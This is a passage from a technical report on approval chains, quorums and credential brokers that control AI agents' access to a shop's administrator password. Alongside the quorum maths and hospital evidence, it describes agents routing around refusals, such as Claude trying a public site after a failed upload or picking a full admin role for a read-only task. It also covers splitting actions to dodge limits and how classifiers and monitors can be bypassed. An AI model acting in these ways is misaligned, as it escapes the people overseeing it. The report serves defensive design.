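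Using models from different developers may not prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In Kohli's main test, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

Song's main experiment gives some evidence for having a different model do one of the two reviews. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer.

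The shop can therefore use a second model as an extra step, as it uses M in the owner chain, but it should not count that model towards the two-person quorum. A model can't be held accountable for its decision, and the same person may control both agents.

### Collusion, coercion and false enrolment

If A and C agree to misuse the password, the broker will release it because both signatures are genuine. Schrock forbids implementers from claiming that a quorum is collusion-proof. However, the signatures identify both people, which may deter them and would help an investigation. Rivas says larger organisations usually require approvals from several departments. This probably makes collusion harder, because the approvers are less likely to work closely together or share a manager.

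Someone who threatens only A can't complete the quorum if the other security staff refuse, but a manager who threatens both A and C can, and the broker will receive two valid signatures.

False enrolment lets one person act as two. If A has two phones and one is registered under B's name, A can provide both approvals. The names and keys differ, so checks 5 and 6 pass. Check 6 catches only the simpler case, in which the same key appears under two names.

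Like Schrock, Kumaresan wants the list of approvers' keys signed with a company key that the collecting service doesn't control. He also requires proof that each new key works. Neither measure proves that B has the phone registered under B's name, so someone at the shop has to check that, preferably by registering the phone with B in person.

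## How much protection do AND, OR and quorum rules give?

How much protection a policy gives depends on how often each approver is wrong and whether the approvers tend to be wrong about the same commands. Anthropic's August 2026 study gives figures on both for a person and a model.

### A person and a model judge the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Auto mode's classifier also judged them.

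The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table is arithmetic from those four counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
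| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic didn't test a policy that combines the two, but the counts show what each combination would have let through:

| Who must approve | Dangerous commands that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person AND model | 110 | 10.4% |
| Model alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Person alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Person OR model | 916 | 87.0% |

An AND rule, which requires both approvals, would have stopped 800 more commands than a person's approval alone, but only 6 more than the model's alone. Under an OR rule, where either approval is enough, most of the commands the model blocks would still run because a person approves them.

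This follows from a general rule. If chain X lets through a share x of harmful commands and chain Y lets through a share y, then

max(x, y) ≤ share passed by X OR Y ≤ x + y

share passed by X AND Y ≤ min(x, y)

however the mistakes are related. An OR policy is at least as permissive as its weakest chain, and an AND chain is at least as strict as its strictest step.

Where a policy falls within these limits depends on how much the mistakes overlap. If the testers had been equally likely to catch any command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught 6, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, probably because some commands look harmless to both. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the commands were all different, but Anthropic doesn't say how many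 different commands it used.

The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often O would catch a harmful request for the administrator password. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. They were answering ordinary prompts in a coding session, whereas O gets a rare request about a database O is responsible for. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. The table contains no harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

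### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But it fits with ordinary use, where Anthropic reports that users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

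Most prompts are for safe commands, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that the same users readily say no when they have something substantial to judge.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

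*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers responsible for real public projects through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

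Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. All the agents they analysed received updates during the period. If the code got better, it was sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Experience may also shift people's attention from approving actions to interrupting the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work, but it doesn't protect against a dropped database table, because the data is already gone by the time anyone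 interrupts.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a mathematical model, without tests on people, that asking a person more often can make a system less safe if their attention runs out. The testers' figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a day's work includes ten dangerous commands. If a filter sends O a handful of prompts that include eight of the ten, and O catches 17% of those eight, O stops 1.4 on average. If O sees every command and catches 5% of the ten, O stops 0.5 on average.

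The number of prompts can also grow quickly. In an example from *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget. That one instruction could lead to hundreds of calls within seconds.

Requests for the shop's administrator password should rarely cause this problem by themselves. But O may be approving dozens of minor requests from other systems every day, and if the password requests arrive in the same app with the same button, O will handle them with the same habits. A separate app or a clearly different screen seems worth having. Schrock limits quorums to rare actions with serious consequences for a similar reason, and recommends that companies monitor how long approvers in each role take to sign and how often they refuse.

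### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each member of the security staff would approve a harmful command with probability p, independently of the others, and the broker asks all n of them. The probability that at least k approve is

P(k of n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For two of three, exactly two people can approve in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three approve with probability p³. Together this gives

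3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.1, a harmful command passes 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for one approver. The improvement over one approver is

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive only when p is below one half. At exactly one half the quorum does as well as one person, and above that it does worse. With approvers as careless as Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, a two-of-three quorum would pass 95.0% of them.

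Adding approvers can weaken protection because if A refuses, B and C can still complete the quorum. If only A and B may approve and both must agree, the probability of approval is p², which is always lower than p.

With a veto, any refusal ends the request, even if the other two people approve it. If the broker waits for all three answers, a harmful command passes only when all three people approve it, with probability p³, or 0.1%. But someone may not answer. If each person answers in time with probability 0.8, and silence doesn't count as a refusal, a harmful command passes 1.8% of the time without the veto and 0.4% with it.

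The veto also blocks more good requests. Suppose each person wrongly refuses 5% of them. If all three answer, the plain two-of-three rule blocks 0.7% of good requests, and the rule with a veto blocks 14.3%. Blocking the index repair means customers get search errors for longer, but the shop could easily tolerate one in seven good requests to delete a table being blocked. It may therefore make sense to apply the veto only to commands that destroy data.

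The same numbers can test the shop's whole policy, in which either the owner chain (O and the model, M) or the security quorum can release the password. Take p = 0.1 for every person and, for M, the 11% that the classifier missed. If all the mistakes are independent, the owner chain passes 0.1 × 0.11 = 1.1% of harmful commands and the quorum passes 2.8%. The policy passes

1 − (1 − 0.011)(1 − 0.028) ≈ 3.9%.

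Replacing M with a perfect model would lower this only to 2.8%, because the security quorum doesn't use M. Requiring M in both chains would lower it to about 1.4% without improving the model. Neither chain could then approve a request that M mistakenly refused, so the shop would need a rule for that case.

Nobody at the shop knows p, and they can't work it out from the refusal rate in the log because most requests are good. Schrock's test requests with deliberately wrong descriptions would give some evidence, but slowly. If A passes 20 such tests in a row, A's rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

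### When approvers share a mistake

The calculations so far assume that people make mistakes independently, which is often false. If the approval app describes the wrong table, everyone who uses it sees the same error. If the engineer has told the whole team that tonight's work is routine, they all start with that belief.

Let c be the probability that something misleads all the approvers together, and let p apply the rest of the time. If k people must all approve, a harmful request passes with probability

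c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

With c = 0.05 and p = 0.1, two mandatory approvers let through about 6.0% of harmful requests and three let through about 5.1%. Adding more approvers cannot bring the risk below 5%. If the approvers' mistakes were independent, the third approver would cut the risk from 1.0% to 0.1%.

Halving c to 2.5% while keeping two approvers gives about 3.5%, which is better and cheaper than adding a third person. The shop could halve c by giving A and C different sources of information. A could read the description in the approval app, and C could read the report of a trial run on a copy of the database.

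AI reviewers are especially likely to share mistakes. Kohli's estimate that nine models were worth about two independent votes came from questions about the logic of sentences, but models also share mistakes on other subjects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, so using models from different suppliers does not guarantee independent reviews.

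*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether voting improves accuracy. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

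These were multiple-choice questions, so two wrong models could give different answers. When a model can only allow or block, two wrong models always agree, so the protection depends on how often they fail on the same command. The 98.4% figure suggests that a veto could use disagreement better than a vote does, because one model that spots a problem can stop the request. But giving each of 15 models a veto would probably also stop a great many good requests. For the shop, one good model and a fixed rule seem better value than a panel of models.

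### Reaching enough approvers

Every mandatory approver is also someone who may be asleep, on a plane or in a meeting. If each person is reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others, a rule that needs both of two people can be satisfied in 0.8² = 64% of cases. With two of three, the figure is

3(0.8²) − 2(0.8³) = 89.6%.

The same formula now gives the probability of something the shop wants. The table compares several rules. Its risk figures assume that p = 0.1 and that the broker gets an answer from every eligible person.

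| Rule | Harmful request passes, independent mistakes | Harmful request passes, 5% chance that all are misled | Enough people reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10.0% | 14.5% | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 64% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 99% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 94% |

Adding eligible approvers without raising the number required makes a quorum easier to reach but weaker. A two-of-five rule is nearly as risky as a single approver, even though two people must approve. Three of five is slightly safer than two of two and far easier to reach, but it interrupts more people for each request, which may make them less careful. The shop could avoid some of the risk of two of five by asking two people first and turning to the others only if one of them doesn't answer, not if one refuses.

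Approvers can also be unreachable for the same reason. If A, B and C all live in the same city, they silence their phones at the same hours, and the chance of reaching two of them at 3 a.m. is far below 90%. Adding one approver in a distant time zone may help more than adding two in the same office.

A rule that often can't be satisfied also becomes a safety problem, because people look for ways around it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of a hospital rule that two nurses must check certain medicines. Nurses skipped the check when no second nurse was free, when they were busy or interrupted, and when they thought the risk was low. The shop's broker enforces every step, so people would look for other ways around the rule, perhaps using emergency access for routine repairs or giving the agent a standing permission.

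### Evidence from hospital double checks

Hospitals have required two-person checks for decades, and researchers have tested them far more thoroughly than approvals for AI agents. The check works like an AND chain because either nurse can stop the dose.

The evidence from medication checks is less encouraging than the formulas. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two checkers prevent more errors than one. Of the only three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association between double checking and errors, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule.

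The protection a two-person rule gives depends largely on whether the second person checks independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did the check almost every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In over 92% of cases, one nurse first told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had worked out. The required checks had no significant association with errors, and each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

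When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. This doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better, because careful nurses may choose to check more often. But someone who asks for a second opinion plausibly has a specific doubt and gets a real answer. The shop could let O call in A when something looks odd, not only when the policy requires it.

Independent double checks seem to catch more errors than single checks, but fewer than they would if the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated. In the randomised simulation *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, two people who each catch 66.3% would together catch about 89%.

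Almost all of the benefit came from experienced nurses, whose rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This is a sign of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The shop should hide A's approval from C, but that doesn't prevent loafing, because both know that the rule needs two people. Telling each approver that the other could be wrong may help, as may reviewing each person's refusals and approvals.

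How much a second checker helps also depends on the kind of error. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, also planted errors in a simulation. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, one nurse noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time and two nurses noticed it every time. For a wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%. The label reveals a wrong vial, while a wrong dose probably shows up only if someone repeats the calculation. Similarly, a second approver who only reads the text of a command can see that it names the wrong database, but may well miss that its condition matches more rows than it should.

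ECRI also cites a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues in which the second nurse had a checklist. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors without a prompt to verify the patient's identity and 80% with one. The shop could add a similar prompt with little work. Before C can sign, the app could ask C to pick the database and table from a list, so that C has to look at both.

Some hospital researchers would make double checks optional. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after a hospital stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase, though a group of this size can't rule out a rise in very rare disasters. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors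 per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

The case for two people is stronger at the shop than on a ward, because these hospital studies cover only honest mistakes, and the shop must also guard against a thief who has an approver's phone and PIN. With one approver, a thief who has A's phone and PIN can release the password at will. With two of two, the thief also needs B to approve a harmful request, which B does 10% of the time if p is 0.1. With two of three, the thief needs approval from only one of B and C, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If B and C are as careless as Anthropic's testers, that chance is 98%.

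## How can a credential be released wrongly when every check works?

The shop's broker can verify every signature, log every verdict and count every quorum correctly, and still release the administrator password for a use the shop would not have wanted. The weakness then lies in how the parts fit together: which chain handles a request, how much the credential allows, who can change the rules, and where the approvers get their information.

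### When the requester picks the chain

Suppose the agent can send its request either to the owner chain, which needs O and the model M, or to the security staff, A, B and C. O knows the database well and often asks questions. The security staff know less about it and usually approve requests within minutes. After a few weeks, the engineer has the agent send every request to them. Nobody has broken a rule, but the database is no longer protected by O's review.

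Under the assumptions used earlier, the owner chain passes 1.1% of harmful requests and the security quorum passes 2.8%. What the whole policy passes depends on who chooses:

| How a request reaches a chain | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|
| The requester always picks security | 2.8% |
| The requester tries one chain, then the other | 3.9% |
| The broker uses security only when O is unreachable (20% of the time) | 1.4% |

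To fix this, the broker should choose the approval chain by a fixed rule. In Hartman's design, requests go to the agent's owner, the team that owns the service or whoever is on call. He also warns that a compromised agent may shape its requests to qualify for automatic approval. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, says that fixed rules must determine a request's final risk level. A model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be misled into rating a dangerous request as low-risk.

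The 1.4% figure holds only if the requester can't influence whether O is reachable when it asks. An agent that asks at 3 a.m. will reach the security chain instead of O, so the shop could hold non-urgent requests until morning.

### A second request after a refusal

At 14:05, O refuses the index repair because a colleague is restoring the table. The agent's task is still unfinished, so at 14:10 it sends the same command to the security staff. A and B approve it with genuine signatures, but nobody has told them why O refused.

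The broker's record of M's refusals should therefore cover every chain, and the next approvers should see it before they sign. A and B could still overrule O if the policy allows it, but they would know they were doing so.

A record that lists only exact commands would miss a different command with the same purpose. Anthropic describes a session among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude, its model, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier in auto mode blocked the attempt. The upload failed because of a technical fault, but an agent could look for another route after a refusal in the same way. The shop should also link refusals to the task, so that the next approver can see what the agent has already tried.

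Claude Code's auto mode has a documented limit on repeated attempts. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This helps when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic says repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context.

When the classifier rightly blocks a command, the decision passes to a person, who is a weaker check. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. A person who has just seen three blocks may be more careful than the testers, who saw none, but also wants the task finished.

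Hard denials counter this because the classifier can't lift them. But they apply only while the classifier is reviewing actions, and Anthropic lets users change a session's permission mode at any time. Fixed deny rules apply in every mode, and Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces them.

For the administrator password, repeated refusals should never lead to a weaker approval chain. After the third refusal, the broker could pause the task until someone other than the engineer who assigned it has reviewed what the agent is trying to do.

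### When emergency access becomes routine

Suppose the shop's emergency chain lets any two of the eight engineers on the on-call rota release the password without M or the fixed rules. The engineers first use it when the site is down and O is on a plane. It works well, so they use it again to fix a slow report, and then for most repairs at night. Six months later, the owner chain handles hardly any night-time requests.

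The chain is a weak two-person rule because any two of the eight engineers can approve a command. If each engineer would independently approve a harmful command 10% of the time, 18.7% of harmful commands would get at least two approvals when the broker asks all eight. If the broker asked only the two engineers on duty and needed both to approve, the figure would be 1%.

This happens because the requester decides what counts as an emergency. The shop can instead have the broker check for an outside sign of trouble, such as an alarm from the monitoring system, or have an incident manager who did not make the request declare the emergency. The broker should also notify O at once, even if O can't answer.

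Hartman's emergency access skips the policy engine, presumably because the engine may be what has failed. Skipping it also removes any ban the engine enforces, such as one on dropping tables. The shop can keep the ban by giving emergency users a separate database account without the right to drop tables or delete backups, so that the database itself enforces the limit.

Removing emergency access would probably make matters worse. Hartman lists undocumented bypasses, created by people under pressure, as a threat, and offers his emergency route as a remedy. Its compulsory review only works if somebody acts on it. For example, if the same engineers use the emergency chain every Tuesday night because O is asleep, the organization needs another database owner in a different time zone.

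### Large actions in small parts

The shop might let O alone approve deletions of up to 1,000 rows and require the security quorum as well for larger ones. An engineer asks the agent to delete 50,000 old orders. The agent hits the limit and splits the job into 50 deletions of 1,000 rows, which O approves over a day. Each approval is valid, but the security staff never review the job, although it is 50 times larger than O may approve alone. The split may be innocent, since deleting from large tables in batches is normal practice.

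The limit failed because it applied to each request separately. Rivas gives the example of a policy that stops automatic approvals once the day's transfers pass a set amount. The shop can do the same with rows. If a new request would delete *s* rows and the broker has approved *S* rows from the same table in the past 24 hours, the broker should apply the rule for a deletion of

s + S

rows. It should use the past 24 hours rather than the calendar day, because a daily total that resets at midnight lets through twice the limit within a few minutes. The total should also cover all agents. Hartman warns that an intruder who controls several agents can combine their narrow credentials, and he recommends looking for patterns across them.

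Adding up requests doesn't help when they release different kinds of data. One request might export order numbers with postcodes, and another order numbers with names. Either file could be harmless alone, but together they show where each customer lives. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and broke the security policy in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, considers the general problem unsolved. A company can still forbid particular combinations of data and record which sources went into each result.

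Another fix is to approve the whole plan instead of each deletion separately. The agent submits all 50 deletions as one request, the broker applies the rule for 50,000 rows, and each approver signs a hash of the whole list. The broker then runs only the commands on that list. O also gets one prompt instead of 50.

### A credential that allows more than the approval

An approver authorizes one index repair, and the broker issues a temporary credential that lasts 15 minutes. The repair takes two minutes. For the other 13, the agent can do anything the credential allows, even though the approver signed off on only one command.

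At two commands a second, 13 minutes is enough for 1,560 commands. An expiry time that seems short to a person is long for an agent. Tallam cites an analysis which finds that, if a company withdraws a permission but lets the credential run until it expires, the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime:

unauthorised operations ∝ speed × lifetime

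If the credential instead works for at most *n* operations before someone must check it again, the agent can't exceed that limit by working faster. For the index repair, *n* can be one. The broker gets the same result by running the command itself.

If the agent must hold a credential, the shop should check what else comes with it. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker points out that a short-lived token often comes with a refresh token that can obtain new ones, so the agent in effect has a long-lived secret. Hartman's design doesn't allow renewal, and it ties each token to a private key that the agent creates for that token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

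Cancelling a token may not stop it working immediately, because services often cache earlier authorisation decisions. Hartman therefore relies mainly on very short token lifetimes. The shop can measure the delay by cancelling a harmless test token and timing how long the database still accepts it.

A credential can also be too broad from the start. Anthropic reports that one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch. A fixed rule could also detect it by comparing the role's permissions with those requested.

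Tallam describes a similar failure that occurred in a production system without any attack. A gateway was supposed to limit each session to one workspace. When it couldn't set that limit, it silently logged the user in without one, so later requests reached material outside the workspace. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. Likewise, if the shop's broker can't create a temporary account limited to the orders table, it must reject the request rather than fall back on the administrator account.

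Standing approvals have the same weakness, since one approval covers many later actions. They are common among users of coding agents. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each one covers a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource, and if someone can audit and revoke it. It advises against approvals that cover every future operation of a type. High-risk operations, such as releasing the administrator password, should not qualify, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

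### Reaching the credential without the broker

The shop moves its administrator password into the broker, but a backup script written three years ago still contains a copy. An agent that can read the script can get the password without anyone's approval. Similarly, PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file.

Copies like this also attract thieves. Hartman describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to pass requests to AI models. The attackers added code that collected cloud keys, configuration files and database passwords from machines running the altered versions. A broker cannot protect a password that is also in one of those files.

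Searching for old copies of the password is worthwhile but will miss some, so the shop should change the password on the day the broker takes over. This makes every old copy useless. The shop should then set the database to accept administrator logins only from the broker. If the old backup script stops working, it was using a copy the shop didn't know about.

Hartman also recommends checking that every administrator login in the database's log matches a release in the broker's log. A login without a match means someone has another way in. He would also plant decoy credentials that nobody has a reason to use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm.

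The password may not be the only credential with this power. An administrator of the shop's cloud account may be able to reset the database password or restore an old copy over the live data, so those powers need equal protection.

### Who can change the rules

D, an engineer who maintains the broker, can edit the policy file alone. D lowers the security quorum from two to one, A approves a request, the broker releases the credential, and D restores the old setting. The broker worked correctly throughout, because the policy required only one approval at the time of release.

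Anyone who can change the rules belongs in the policy when the shop works out who can release the password. If P is the written policy and E is the condition for changing it, the effective policy is

P ∨ E.

If D can make changes alone, D needs only one cooperative approver to release the password, and another small edit would remove even that requirement, making D a sufficient set with one member. If a change needs two of the three security staff, P already covers E, because any two of them can already release the password.

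Changes to the rules therefore need at least as much protection as the credential. The rules here include the policy file, the list of approvers, the groups in the company's login system, the broker's code and the procedure for replacing a lost phone. If one help-desk worker can register a new phone for O, that worker can approve as O. Someone who controls the list of approvers could also enrol one person twice.

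Rivas wants policy changes approved under the current policy and explains how to enforce this against a database administrator who can edit the stored policy directly. The people who approve a policy sign it with their own keys, and the system rejects any version without the required signatures. The shop could also delay a looser policy for a day before it takes effect and notify every approver. O and the security staff could then have seen D's brief change before anyone could use it.

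An agent must not be able to change its own rules. In Claude Code, the classifier ignores rules stored in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project or a build step could otherwise add exceptions for itself. The classifier also trusts only the code repositories that the project was linked to when the session began, so the agent can't add a trusted destination later.

Well-intentioned policy edits can also remove protection. Claude Code's built-in lists of hard and soft denials stay in force only if a custom list includes a marker that refers to them. Someone who adds a hard denial but leaves out the marker removes the built-in ban on sending data outside, even though they meant to add protection. Anthropic provides a command that prints the rules in effect. The shop's broker should have one too, and whoever approves a policy change should read its output as well as the edited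 lines.

### Several signers and one false display: Bybit

On 21 February 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in a transaction that its own staff had signed. Bybit (2025) said the theft happened during a scheduled transfer from a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline, to a wallet connected to the internet. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says several employees had to sign each such transfer, and the security firm CertiK counted three valid signatures on this one. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

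The signers used Safe{Wallet}, software from another company. The wallet team found that attackers had compromised a developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised transaction, according to a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation. According to Bybit (2025), two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in at the exchange. Outside researchers found no flaw in the smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold the money and check the signatures, so the signature check appears to have worked as designed.

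The signers in the Bybit hack saw a false display. In Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, says that all the signers saw an interface with the correct address. CertiK reports that the page showed a legitimate transaction while a different one went to the hardware devices that held the signing keys. A fourth signer looking at the same page would probably have signed too.

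The signers had a second source of information, their hardware devices. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, says they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices. The details may have been hard to interpret. Rivas warns that approvers who lack tools to understand a transaction will probably make mistakes. He recommends translating each transaction into plain actions and simulating its effects, including any change of ownership.

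According to CertiK's account, the transaction replaced the program that enforced the wallet's signature rule with a malicious one. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but they were approving a rule change that let the attackers drain the wallet. If the shop's system handled rule changes through a separate route, it could refuse one that arrives as a payment.

Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* says the company was following the industry's best practices at the time of the heist. Within a month, it had completed nine security audits and adopted more than 50 new measures.

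An agent's own summary can have the same effect as the false page. AWS wants approvers to receive the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, since the action alone may not give them enough information. The reasoning is useful, but if it is wrong, it can mislead O, A and C in the same way. At least one approver should work from something the agent didn't write, such as a trial-run report.

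### Tests an operator can run

The shop can look for most of these weaknesses before they cause harm:

1. **List the smallest sufficient sets.** The list should include people who can change the rules, replace an approver's phone or use emergency access. For the policy with D and the emergency chain, it contains O with M, each pair of security staff, each pair of on-call engineers, and D. The last entry shows at once what needs fixing. The shop should make a new list after every change to the policy or the teams.
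2. **Send requests that the broker should refuse.** These can include a request that O has already refused, a deletion that exceeds the daily total, and a command with an expired approval. They should use a test database, so that a failed test does no damage. Thakker recommends running known cases automatically whenever someone adds a tool or connector.
3. **Review each use of emergency access.** A reviewer who took no part should find out who declared the emergency, whether anyone tried the usual approvers, which commands ran, and whether the credential has stopped working.
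4. **Count releases by chain.** If nearly all of them go through security while O is at work, someone is choosing the easier chain. AWS recommends checking approval records regularly for signs of tired reviewers and inefficient steps.
5. **Practise recovery.** Thakker suggests asking how the team would know that an attacker had gone after it ended a hijacked session. The agent may have left instructions in its memory or in a shared file, where the next session would pick them up. The team has to clean everything the agent could write to, as well as cancel its credentials.

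### The cost of refusing too much

A broker that refused everything would pass the second test, but the shop's index would stay broken. AWS treats approval steps without time limits or substitute reviewers as a design fault, because work stops whenever a reviewer is away. It recommends passing unanswered requests to someone else and refusing them only if nobody responds.

The shop can compare the costs roughly. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the damage from one of them, and *D* the cost of refusing a good request. An extra step that stops a share *a* of the harmful requests that would otherwise pass, and a share *b* of the good ones, is worth having if

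h × a × H > (1 − h) × b × D.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $1 million, and an extra step would stop half of the harmful requests and 5% of the good ones. The step would save about $500 per request on average. If a refused repair costs $2,000, the step costs about $100 per request and is worth having. If the site is down and a refused repair costs $20,000, the step costs about $1,000 per request and isn't worth having. This is a reasonable argument for different rules in an emergency, provided the emergency is real.

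The calculation leaves out what people do after a refusal. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks entirely. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of those rules permit any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice means almost anything. The shop's broker doesn't allow exceptions like these, but an engineer who has waited two hours for O may keep a copy of the password the next time the broker releases it. The shop should record how long good requests wait and how many it wrongly refuses, and fix the slow chain before people stop using it.

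## What do laws, standards and AI developers require?

The shop has chosen every rule in its policy so far, including O's approval, the model's review and the security quorum. Some organisations have less freedom because a law may apply to them, or a regulator or contract may hold them to a standard. But much of what companies publish about controlling agents is voluntary.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

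*Article 14*, the European Commission's current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so an approval chain is one possible measure.

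The EU AI Act does not cover agents' use of privileged credentials in general. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by listed EU product laws and needs a third-party safety assessment. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The power of a system's credentials is not a criterion, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it could delete every order in a shop.

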